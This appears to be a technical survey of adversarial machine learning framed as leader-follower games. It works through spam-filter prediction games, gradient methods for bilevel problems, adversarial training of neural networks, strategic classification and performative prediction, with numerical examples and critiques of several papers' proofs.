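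The splitting method's guarantee of a global optimum also has a gap. The convergence proof shows that the method approaches points where the error has zero slope along the sphere, then treats every such point as a global optimum. In the one-feature example, a weight of 4.24 gives zero slope, but the squared error there is 5, the highest on the circle. Wang and colleagues' 2022 condition rules out such points. In the 2026 tests, however, the splitting method's errors were within 0.01% of the cone program's, so the gap had no visible effect there.

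### How far the solved case is from practice

The artificial data sets are large, but the real ones in these papers are small.

| Data set | Examples | Features | What the adversary wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 1,599 | 11 | a higher quality score |
| Insurance | 1,338 | 7 | a lower predicted medical bill |
| Residential buildings | 372 | 107 | a higher predicted sale price |
| Blog posts | 52,397 | 281 | a different predicted number of comments |

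None of the data sets contains spam, and in all of them the researchers invented the adversary's targets. Bishop and colleagues assumed that "modest" insurance customers want a prediction $100 below their true bill and "severe" ones want $300 below. When the penalty for changing data was fairly high (γ above 0.5), the game's predictions were more accurate than ridge regression's (least squares with a penalty on large weights) by at least $45 for modest customers and at least $120 for severe ones.

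These results probably depend heavily on how the researchers set the targets. A customer who aims for exactly $100 below the true bill has to know that bill, so the altered features give the insurer information about it. Under the response formula, large weights pull every prediction towards the target, which is within $100 of the truth for every modest customer. The errors that Bishop and colleagues plot fit this explanation. For modest customers, they correspond to a typical error of less than about $135, on bills between $1,000 and $63,000. A linear model could hardly predict medical bills that closely from honest answers about age, body mass index and smoking. Real customers don't know their future bills, so their false answers would not help the insurer in this way.

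The wine test is more convincing. In it, "severe" producers want a score of at least 8 out of 10 whatever their wine deserves, so their target is a poor guide to the true score. The game's predictions were more than one point more accurate than ridge regression's when γ was above 0.1. However, the simulated producers had exactly the costs that the learner assumed.

Both tests also included Brückner and Scheffer's general formulation with a solver that finds only local optima, and this baseline did worse than the global method. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020) thought the baseline looked "suspiciously bad", though the authors' reply settled that concern. Another reviewer called the model natural but narrow in its likely uses, and the narrow setting was also the main concern in the meta-review.

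The method is narrow for several reasons. The learner needs training examples that are known to be genuine and that record what each adversary wants. Bishop and colleagues call this a disadvantage of their approach, since in many cases nobody can know those aims in advance. The squared distance treats every feature as equally easy to change, so in the insurance data a customer can be changed to 40% of a smoker as easily as made slightly younger. Squared loss is also a poor fit for classification because it can penalize correct predictions. If spam has the label 1, a message that scores 3 counts as an error of 2, even though the filter correctly blocks it.

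The method is also hard to extend beyond linear models. A kernel lets ordinary least squares fit curved patterns because the best weights are always a combination of the training examples. In the SPG-LS, the prediction also depends on the length of *w*, so weights outside those combinations may do better. Bishop and colleagues offer a kernel version but guarantee only the best solution among those combinations. A company could instead run the linear game on features from a trained neural network, but the adversary in the model would change those features directly, and many of the resulting feature lists would match no real input. The 2026 paper leaves highly nonlinear predictors to future work.

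A solver's speed does not determine whether its solution generalises from a sample. Li and Liu, in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, studied generalisation on data generated by the game. They assume that the features and the adversary's targets are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that each *y* is the prediction of a learner with some true weights after the adversary responds, plus noise. Under these assumptions, they prove that the sphere method's weights approach the true ones as the sample grows.

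The paper's argument reduces the game to a least-squares problem. The theorem lets the number of features grow in proportion to the number of examples, which is hard to reconcile with a standard result about such problems. With normally distributed data like the paper's and twice as many examples as features, the squared error in the estimated weights stays close to the variance of the noise, however large the sample. The theorem's conclusion is more plausible when the number of features stays fixed, but even then it applies only if adversaries behave exactly as the model assumes.

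### Following the slope through the adversary's response

For models without a formula like the one above, the learner can still try to improve its commitment step by step. It needs to know how its payoff changes when it adjusts its own choice, including the change that comes through the adversary's response:

total slope = direct effect + (effect of the response on the learner) × (change in the response)

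Deep learning software can compute the direct effect and the effect of the response on the learner. The change in the response is harder to compute, because the response is the outcome of another optimisation.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, test their approach on a game simple enough to solve by hand. In one dimension, the leader chooses *a* to maximise −7*a* − *b*², and the follower chooses *b* to maximise −3(*b* − *a*)². The follower's best response is *b* = *a*, so the leader maximises −7*a* − *a*² and chooses *a* = −3.5. If the leader instead treated *b* as fixed, the slope of its payoff in *a* would always be −7, and it would keep lowering *a* forever.

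Their approach replaces the follower's exact best response with a fixed number of gradient steps and differentiates through all of them. In this game, if the follower starts at zero and uses their step size of 0.1, each step closes 60% of its remaining distance to *a*. After *T* steps, *b* is (1 − 0.4*ᵀ*)*a*, and the leader optimises against that response. The table shows how the number of simulated steps affects the leader's choice and the leader's payoff when a real follower responds in full.

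| Simulated steps | Leader's choice | Leader's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.72 | −26.5 |
| 2 | −4.96 | 10.1 |
| 3 | −4.00 | 12.0 |
| 40 | −3.50 | 12.25 |

With one step, the leader trains against a follower that is too slow and gets a negative payoff, when choosing zero would have given it a payoff of zero. Three steps are nearly enough here because the follower's objective is a parabola. Naveiro and Ríos Insua used 40 steps.

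The slope can be computed backward or forward. The backward method runs the follower's steps, stores them all, and then works back from the last to the first. Its running time is roughly a fixed multiple of the time needed to evaluate the payoffs once, regardless of the number of variables, but its memory use grows with the number of steps. The forward method updates the slope alongside each step and stores only the latest step, but its running time is a multiple that grows with the number of variables the follower controls.

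The difference between the forward and backward methods matters for a game as large as spam filtering. In Brückner and Scheffer's example with 400 emails, the follower controls more than 216 million numbers. Storing 40 steps would require more than 8 billion numbers, or about 35 gigabytes at ordinary precision, and the forward method would take millions of times as long as the backward one. Working on a few emails at a time reduces the memory needed. Even so, these methods scale better than most older general-purpose ones. According to Naveiro and Ríos Insua, the older methods have to solve a number of follower problems that grows exponentially with the number of the leader's variables.

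A different route skips the follower's steps and uses the condition that holds at the end of them. At a smooth best response, the slope of the follower's cost is zero. If the leader changes its choice slightly, the follower has to move just enough to bring that slope back to zero. This gives

change in the response = −(curvature of the follower's cost)⁻¹ × (effect of the leader's choice on the follower's slope)

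In the example, the follower's cost is 3(*b* − *a*)², the curvature is 6 and the effect of *a* on the slope is −6. The response therefore changes by 1 for each unit of change in *a*, which is correct because the follower's best response is *b* = *a*. The leader doesn't need to store any steps, but in a large game the curvature is a matrix with a row and a column for every number the follower controls. The formula also requires that the follower has reached its best response and that the matrix has an inverse.

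In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) built learning rules on this condition. In one of them, the follower also learns by gradient steps, but at a faster rate than the leader, so that it stays close to its best response. They tested the rules on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another learns to distinguish it from real data. When both networks take ordinary gradient steps at the same time, their parameters can cycle without settling on a solution. The leader's rule removed this cycling and often reached a satisfactory solution quickly.

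### What the gradient methods guarantee

Naveiro and Ríos Insua prove that the follower's simulated steps converge to its best response, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. They assume that the follower has a single best response to every choice by the leader, and that the gradient of the follower's payoff always leads towards that response. The proof covers only the follower's steps; the leader also uses gradient steps to increase its own payoff, and may stop at a local maximum.

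Fiez and colleagues prove more about where the leader ends up, but their guarantees are also local. They define a differential Stackelberg equilibrium as a pair of choices at which the follower's loss has zero slope with respect to its own choice, and the leader's loss, accounting for the follower's response, has zero slope and curves upwards in every direction. In zero-sum games, the only stable resting points of their learning rule are these equilibria, so a leader that starts close enough to one will reach it. In general-sum games such as spam filtering, the rule with a learning follower converges to a stable resting point, but that point may not be an equilibrium.

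Both approaches can fail badly when the follower's problem isn't convex. Suppose a spammer can disguise a message by rewording it or by moving the text into an image. The number *u* is near −1 for rewording and near 1 for an image, and the spammer's loss is (*u*² − 1)² − *wu*, where *w* is the filter's setting. This loss has two local minima, one for each disguise. Rewording gives the lower loss when *w* is negative and the image does when *w* is positive, so the spammer's best response jumps as *w* passes zero.

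Suppose the provider's cost is (*w* − 0.5)² + *u*, so it prefers a setting of 0.5 but finds images much harder to deal with than reworded messages. Its best choice is a setting just below zero, where spammers reword their messages and its cost is about −0.75. A gradient method that starts at 0.3, with the simulated spammer using images, settles near 0.45 at a cost of about 1.05. It stops there because the slope is zero, and the calculation includes no information that a slightly negative setting would make the spammer switch to rewording.

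The opposite error is more dangerous. If the simulated spammer starts with rewording and takes small steps, it keeps rewording even at *w* = 0.5, where the image is the better disguise. The provider then expects a cost of about −0.93, but a real spammer who tries both disguises will choose the image, and the provider's cost will be about 1.06.

Attacking a neural network is usually a problem with many such valleys, because the network's output can rise and fall repeatedly as its input changes. Running the simulated attack from several random starting points, as adversarial training often does, makes the learner less likely to miss the best attack, but doesn't guarantee that the learner will find it.

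## Is adversarial training already a Stackelberg game?

Adversarial training has the order of moves of a Stackelberg game, with the learner as leader. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the learner's problem in the form that many later methods start from:

minimise over θ the average, over examples (*x*, *y*), of the largest L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) that any allowed δ can produce

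Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss, and δ is a perturbation (a change to the input). For images, δ can usually change each colour value by at most ε. The attacker picks δ after the learner has fixed θ, so it is a follower that sees the model. It maximises the same loss that the learner minimises, so the game is zero-sum. Brückner and Scheffer's worst-case spam game takes the same form if we replace its transformation cost with a limit on how much the attacker can change each email.

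As in other zero-sum games, moving first gives the learner no advantage here. An attacker who loses nothing by altering inputs never has a reason to limit the attack.

### What the attack does to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, we can work out the attack by hand. The margin of an example is its label times its score, *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*), which is positive when the classifier is right. If the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, it does the most damage by moving every feature the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of 2 and −1 and ε = 0.1, it falls by 0.3. If ε instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and changed examples, the attacker moves the example along *w*, and the margin falls by ε‖*w*‖.

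Both are cases of one rule. The margin falls by ε times the dual norm of the weights, written ‖*w*‖\*, which is the largest value that *w*·δ can reach when δ has size 1. With the hinge loss, the learner therefore minimises

Σ max(0, 1 − *yᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ* + *b*) + ε‖*w*‖\*)

The follower no longer appears, and the remaining problem is convex. It resembles ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, but the penalty is inside the maximum, so it applies only to examples that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong.

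*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) shows that training against an attacker is exactly the same as regularization under two conditions. The attacker must have one total budget for changes to all the training examples, and no linear classifier may separate the two classes perfectly. The table shows why the shared budget matters, using three messages and a filter whose weights have length 1.

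| | Loss at margin −0.5 | Loss at margin 0.5 | Loss at margin 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Each message can move 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.6 |
| All messages share 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.3 |

An attacker with a budget shared across messages can spend all of it on one that the filter already misclassifies, where every bit of movement adds to the loss. The total loss then rises by exactly the budget times ‖*w*‖. If the classes can't be separated, every filter misclassifies some message, so the learner minimises the ordinary hinge loss plus a fixed multiple of ‖*w*‖. This is the standard SVM, except that the SVM usually squares the norm, which only changes how heavily the penalty counts. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) lists similar results for ridge regression and the lasso, two penalised forms of least squares, where the examples also share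 a budget.

Xu and colleagues regard separate limits for each example as too cautious, because they let the attacker move every example at once. The objection is fair when the disturbance is random noise, but separate limits describe spam better, because rewording one message doesn't reduce how much a spammer can reword the next.

The equivalence also implies that the ordinary SVM used for comparison in the 2011 spam experiment already had some protection against altered messages, because it had a penalty on its weights. It wasn't designed with an adversary in mind. The protection is hard to quantify because, with 400 training messages and hundreds of thousands of words, some linear filter almost certainly separates the classes perfectly. In that case, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the loss under a shared-budget attack.

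### Training a neural network against its own attacker

A neural network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues simulate the attacker with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each training image, the attacker starts from a random point within the limit. It calculates how the loss changes with each colour value, moves every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that passes the limit. After several such steps, the learner adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on the altered images, and the cycle repeats with new images. On CIFAR-10, the attacker took seven steps of 2 within a limit of 8, with colour values measured from 0 to 255.

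When the learner adjusts its parameters, it treats the altered images as fixed. The algorithm appears to depart from the game here because it leaves out the part of the leader's gradient that comes through the follower's response.

In a zero-sum game this omission can be harmless. Once the attacker has found the worst perturbation, no small allowed change to it can raise the loss, so a small shift in the attacker's response has no first-order effect on the learner's loss. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attacker has found the true maximum, the slope with the perturbation held fixed gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

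If a learner's loss is θ² + 2θδ − δ², an attacker maximises it by choosing δ = θ. The loss is then 2θ², which has a slope of 4 at θ = 1. The learner can get the same slope by holding δ fixed at 1 and differentiating the original loss, which gives 2θ + 2δ = 4. If the simulated attacker stops halfway, at δ = 0.5, this shortcut gives a slope of 3. In general-sum games, such as Naveiro and Ríos Insua's example, holding δ fixed can give the wrong slope even if the follower responds perfectly.

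Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the theorem's conditions holds for their networks, because the networks are not differentiable everywhere and the attacker finds only approximate maxima. They rely on experiments instead. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images and found many separate maxima with very similar losses. They don't rule out rare maxima with much higher losses that gradient methods fail to reach.

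The resulting networks were far more robust than ordinary ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under the strongest attack. Network size mattered a great deal, since small networks trained against a strong attacker sometimes put every image in the same class.

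Robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, has risen a good deal since then. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 70.69% for a 2023 network on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8. That network is now fifth on RobustBench, the main leaderboard, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so the best model does better. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than the 2017 test, so the comparison with 45.8% probably understates the progress. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4, *VanillaBench* (2026) finds robust accuracies between 26% and 64%.

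Even with these gains, robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* reports a gap of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points between robust and ordinary CIFAR-10 models of the same design.

### Is the equilibrium the best possible defence?

This training can be described without game theory, and Mądry and colleagues present their method as robust optimisation. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) later proved that the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium for networks of a fixed size whose parameters stay within a fixed range. Treating the learner as the leader helps because the game may have no Nash equilibrium unless the players randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both sides randomise. But the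 proof that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists uses little more than the fact that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a lowest point, and it doesn't show how to find that point.

Gao and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, which uses the margin loss (the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class) instead of the usual loss. According to the theorem, the equilibrium network then has the highest robust accuracy of any network of that size. In principle, this would make adversarial training the best possible defence.

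The proof seems to have a gap. Its last step assumes that the network with the lowest average margin loss also makes the fewest errors, which doesn't follow. Suppose there are two images and two candidate networks. Under attack, the first network has margin losses of −10 and 1, so it gets one image wrong and its average loss is −4.5. The second has losses of −1 and −1, so it gets both images right and its average loss is −1. The learner in this game would pick the first network because its average loss is lower, even though it makes more errors.

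Their comparison of different orders of play is better supported. The learner's equilibrium loss when it leads is at least as high as when both sides move at once and may randomise, which in turn is at least as high as when the attacker leads. A leader that can't randomise may do worse, as in rock-paper-scissors.

They also tested whether a robust network can become more accurate on unaltered images without losing robustness. They retrained two small adversarially trained networks on unaltered images, letting the parameters change by at most 3%. The larger network's ordinary accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, while its robust accuracy stayed at about 40%. They measured accuracy on 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, so the improvement may be smaller on new images.

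### When best responses go round in circles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can fail, even for a linear classifier, when the learner retrains completely on the altered data before the attacker moves again.

If a feature averages 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, and an attacker can move it by 0.02, the learner and the attacker never settle. When the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers the first class's average to −0.01. The learner fits this data and switches to a negative weight. The attacker then raises the first class's average from its original 0.01 to 0.03, and the learner switches back.

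The game does have a Nash equilibrium, and all its equilibria give the same classifier. In equilibrium, the attacker moves the feature by just 0.01, so that both classes average zero, and the learner gives it no weight. Because the learner ignores the feature, the attacker is indifferent between all perturbations of it, much like the spammer in the filter game. But the equilibrium holds only if the attacker chooses the 0.01 shift, since any other would give the learner a reason to use the feature again.

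Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with about 2,000 weak features of this kind and one strong feature, which matched the true label 70% of the time and which the attacker couldn't overturn. With alternating training, the classifier had 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. They also trained a classifier by putting the formula for the worst perturbation into the learner's loss, which amounts to solving the leader's problem. That classifier had 70% accuracy in both cases, the most the strong feature allows.

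A second test used the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with a limit of 64 out of 255. After ten rounds, the leader's classifier had a robust accuracy of about 80%, compared with about 20% for alternating training. In these runs the learner took five gradient steps between attacks. When it took one, the two methods performed about equally well. Adding a second step lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by 10%.

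This largely reconciles the result with Danskin's theorem. In the example above, any nonzero weight on the weak feature raises the worst-case loss. A small step against a fresh attack therefore moves the weight towards zero, while a full best response to an old attack moves it past zero. Standard adversarial training takes one small step per attack, so it behaves more like a leader than the alternating game does.

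It is unclear how far this carries over to deep networks. According to *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), earlier equilibrium analyses of adversarial training covered only toy models, such as linear classifiers with normally distributed features.

### Anticipating a deliberately weak attacker

*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) restores the missing part of the slope. The paper covers language tasks and aims to improve accuracy on ordinary text, without considering a real attacker. Its simulated attacker shifts the numbers that represent each word to change the model's predictions as much as possible. The learner minimises its ordinary loss plus a multiple of that change, which pushes it towards models that treat similar inputs alike. Zuo, Liang and colleagues compute the full slope by differentiating through each of the attacker's steps,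 the same unrolling that Naveiro and Ríos Insua use.

Zuo and colleagues argue that the usual zero-sum formulation gives neither player priority. That describes the usual algorithm better than the problem, since a minimum over a maximum already makes the learner move first. The attacker's and learner's interests in the perturbation are directly opposed here too, so by Danskin's theorem the extra term would vanish if the attacker reached its maximum. The term matters because Zuo and colleagues stop the attacker after a few steps to keep the perturbations mild. In the numerical example above, the extra term raises the slope from 3 to 3.5 when the attacker stops halfway.

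The gains were consistent. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over three runs. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training method | English–Vietnamese | German–English | French–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Best earlier adversarial method | 31.6 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| With the leader's full slope | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 |

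On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a small BERT model trained this way averaged 84.5, compared with 84.0 for a larger BERT model with ordinary training. These results suggest that the leader's full slope is useful when the simulated follower is weak. They are not evidence about security, because the learner is trained to anticipate an attacker that its designers deliberately weakened.

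### Should the attacker maximise a different loss?

In adversarial training, the learner and the attacker usually both optimize cross-entropy, a smooth loss that is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The learner's real goal is to make fewer errors, but the error on each example is either 0 or 1, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that cross-entropy is a sound substitute for the learner but not for the attacker. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so the learner limits its error by minimizing it, but an attacker who increases it may not cause an error.

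Suppose a model chooses among ten classes, and the attacker has two perturbations available. The first gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one wrong class 9% and the other eight 10% each. The model still classifies the input correctly, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. The second gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%, so the model makes an error, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

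Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker maximise the margin loss, running a separate attack for each wrong class and keeping the strongest. If the largest value found is positive, the model makes an error. If the true maximum is negative, no allowed perturbation causes one. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the altered images, so the two sides now have different objectives and the problem becomes a general-sum bilevel problem.

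They trained a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at its best point during training and at the end. In ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls as training continues, a problem called robust overfitting. In the table, APGD is a refined version of PGD, and the figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Training attack | No attack, best | PGD, best | PGD, end | APGD, best | APGD, end |
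|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 81.96 | 42.66 | 1.62 | 41.56 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| Margin attack, 10 steps | 85.37 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| Margin attack, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

The margin attack almost eliminates robust overfitting. But with ten steps, its best robust accuracy is about the same as PGD's, so it adds little robustness if training is stopped at the right moment. It also needs nine attacks per image instead of one. The size of its advantage at the end of training is uncertain, because it is 5.6 points when measured with PGD but only 1.5 with APGD.

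One-step training shows that a learner preparing for a weak follower can do badly against a stronger one. By the end of training, the network classified 94% of images correctly under the one-step attack it had trained against, compared with 75% of unaltered images, but it was almost useless against any stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues had seen similar behaviour and explained that a one-step attacker produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them.

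In Robey and colleagues' formulation, the attacker no longer maximises the learner's loss, so Danskin's theorem no longer justifies holding the perturbation fixed. Their algorithm still holds it fixed, though the results suggest that this does little damage in practice. Their objection does not apply when there are only two classes, because cross-entropy then rises whenever the margin loss does. Both losses therefore have the same worst perturbation, and a spam filter would gain nothing from their formulation.

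This game is non-zero-sum only because the attacker and the learner need different smooth surrogates for the number of errors. The attacker still tries to raise that number and the learner to lower it, so the attacker has no interests of its own beyond causing errors.

### What the limit leaves out

All these versions omit three things that the 2011 spam game included or could include: an attacker with an aim beyond harming the learner, a penalty for changes within the limit, and the option not to attack. In standard adversarial training, the attacker alters an image even when the model's answer stays the same. Balcan and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which the attacker leaves an input alone unless changing it causes an error.

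Which model is better depends on how often attacks happen. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' robust network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Under attack, the robust network was right 45.8% of the time. If we assume that the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, the two make equally many errors when about 15% of images come from an attacker. Below that share, the ordinary network is better, unless errors caused by attackers do more harm than others. The min-max problem leaves this share out, because it treats every image as if an attacker had altered it.

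But a worst-case bound covers every adversary within the limit, whatever that adversary wants. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss stays small under the most damaging allowed perturbation, no allowed attack can fool the model. The minimax learner in the spam game had the same kind of guarantee.

This is an advantage over the Stackelberg prediction game, which needs the adversary's whole cost function. But the bound's reliability depends on how well the search finds the worst case. A robust accuracy of 70.69% means a particular set of attacks failed on that share of images, and a better attack might succeed on some of them. The attacks worked on the other 29%, and the worst case doesn't show whether a real adversary would want those errors.

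The learner must still choose the limit, and a sensible choice depends on the adversary's motives. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could withstand it. For spam, we can derive a limit from the spammer's costs and gains. If getting a message through is worth 1 to a spammer, and moving it a distance *d* costs 4*d*², the spammer will never move it farther than 0.5. A filter that withstands every move up to 0.5 is safe from this spammer, and from any other with higher costs or less to gain. A spammer to whom delivery is worth 4 will move a message as far as 1, and the guarantee doesn't cover moves beyond 0.5.

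## Where has the leader-follower model become standard in machine learning?

The leader-follower model is the usual starting point in strategic classification, which studies classifiers applied to people who can change their features to get a better decision. These people are typically loan applicants or students, not attackers. The broader field of performative prediction studies any model whose use changes the data it has to predict, and includes the same game as a special case.

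### A cut-off that allows for faking

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the basic game. Its opening example is a school that considers the number of books in an applicant's home because it is highly correlated with success at school. Parents who know this can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

The learner publishes a classifier that gives each person +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). Applicants see the classifier and may change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so an applicant changes their features only if a change costing less than 2 would get them accepted. The learner's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly, where the correct answer depends on their original features. Both sides can do well at once, as when a good student gets into a good college, so Hardt and colleagues consider zero-sum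 models a poor fit.

Suppose a university wants to admit every student whose true score is above 60, and each faked point reduces a student's payoff by 1. The table shows what happens to five students under two published cut-offs.

| True score | Cut-off 60 | Cut-off 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | rejected | rejected |
| 59 | pays 1, accepted | rejected |
| 60.5 | accepted | pays 1.5, accepted |
| 61.5 | accepted | pays 0.5, accepted |
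| 63 | accepted | accepted |

A cut-off of 60 admits everyone whose true score is above 58, because students can fake up to 2 points. Raising it to 62 makes every decision correct, but students between 60 and 62 now have to fake points to get places they deserve. The university's payoff doesn't include this burden on students. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier papers that found this kind of harm to social welfare when the decision-maker leads.

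The higher cut-off works only because all students have the same costs. If a richer student pays 0.5 per point, that student can add almost 4 points before the expense exceeds the value of the place. With a cut-off of 62, a richer student at 58.5 can get in by paying 1.75. A cut-off of 64 would keep that student out, but it would also exclude qualified poorer students between 60 and 62.

### Why the costs matter more than the data

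The main theorem covers separable costs, where changing features from *x* to *y* costs

max(0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*))

In the simplest case, *c*₁ and *c*₂ assign the same prices. A family with 50 books that wants 100 pays for 50 more, and getting rid of books is free. Hardt and colleagues also require that everyone has a free option, such as leaving their features unchanged.

With such costs, only the lowest price among the accepted features affects who gets in, because any applicant who wants to be accepted looks for the features with that price. The learner can therefore accept everyone whose features are worth at least *s*, and it only has to find the best *s*. The algorithm computes *c*₁ for each labelled example and tries a cut-off about 2 above each value. For each cut-off, it counts the mistakes it would make if everyone who could profitably reach the cut-off did so, and it publishes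 the cut-off with the fewest mistakes.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, this classifier is very likely to be almost as accurate as the best possible classifier against applicants who respond optimally. The result holds for any true pattern of labels, even one that no efficient algorithm could learn. It is weaker than it sounds, because the algorithm doesn't learn the pattern. The algorithm only searches for a single number, and the price list determines the rest of the classifier. If the most informative feature is free to fake, the classifier ignores it, and the best possible accuracy may be low.

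With other cost functions, finding a nearly optimal classifier can be NP-hard, even if the cost behaves like an ordinary distance. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to applicants who can choose the lowest of *k* separable costs, but its running time grows as the number of examples raised to the power *k*. With 1,000 examples and three costs, there are about a billion combinations of cut-offs.

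"Strategic Classification" (Hardt et al., 2016) names Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 game as the closest earlier work and describes two differences. The 2011 game defines its equilibrium on the training sample, while Hardt et al. define theirs on the whole population, so they have to prove that results from a sample carry over. The 2011 game also concentrates on linear classifiers with a fixed cut-off and squared-distance costs. Squared distance isn't separable, so neither paper's results contain the other's.

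### A test with spammers who respond

Hardt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them labelled as spam. They used 15 of the 60 available features and set the coefficients of the cost function by hand. The coefficient is 1 for gaining followers and 0.1 for adding words. Removing a web address also has a coefficient of 1, because a spammer who deletes the link loses business.

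The comparison was with an ordinary linear SVM. In the test, simulated spammers responded optimally to whichever classifier they faced. Their costs also differed from the ones the algorithm assumed. Hardt and colleagues added a squared-distance term to the true costs and gave the algorithm a distorted price list, in one series of tests at an angle of about 23 degrees to the true one. The algorithm still beat the SVM, even when spammers could change their features only a little. (The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't list them.)

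They also blended the SVM's weights into the price list, which gave higher accuracy over a wide range of settings. At one end of that range, the classifier is the SVM with a stricter cut-off, much as the university raised its cut-off from 60 to 62.

This is better evidence about anticipating a response than the 2011 test, in which no spammer saw the filters. However, the spammers here were still simulated. Hardt and colleagues call their cost coefficients rather arbitrary, and the true costs in their test were variations on those same coefficients.

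### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The forecast changes the outcome even though no one is trying to fool the bank. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes all such cases with a distribution map, which gives the distribution D(θ) of the data that appear once a model θ is in use.

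They distinguish two goals. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it brings about. A performatively stable model is the best model for the data it brings about, so retraining on those data doesn't change it. The two can differ, as in their example of a biased coin. A feature *X* is either 1 or −1, the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θ*X*, and the actual chance is 0.5 + μ*X* + εθ*X*. The table shows the case *X* = 1 with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25.

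| Model | θ | Forecast | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.20 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.27 | 77% | 77% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal forecast is 10 points too high, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. It is optimal only in the sense that the learner's loss is low. If the coin were a borrower, the bank would be reducing its forecasting error by causing more defaults.

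In the coin example, repeated retraining moves θ from 0.20 to 0.25 to 0.2625 and towards the stable value of 0.27. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to the stable model if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures the loss's curvature and β its smoothness. If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining may not converge.

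In the one-feature spam game, whether retraining converges depends on the weight penalty λ. With λ = 1/8, a provider that retrains on the latest spam changes its weight from *w* to 4 − *w*, so a weight that starts at 4 alternates between 4 and 0 forever. With λ = 1/4, the new weight is 2 − *w*/2, and retraining settles at 1.33. The condition for convergence just fails at λ = 1/8 and holds for any larger penalty.

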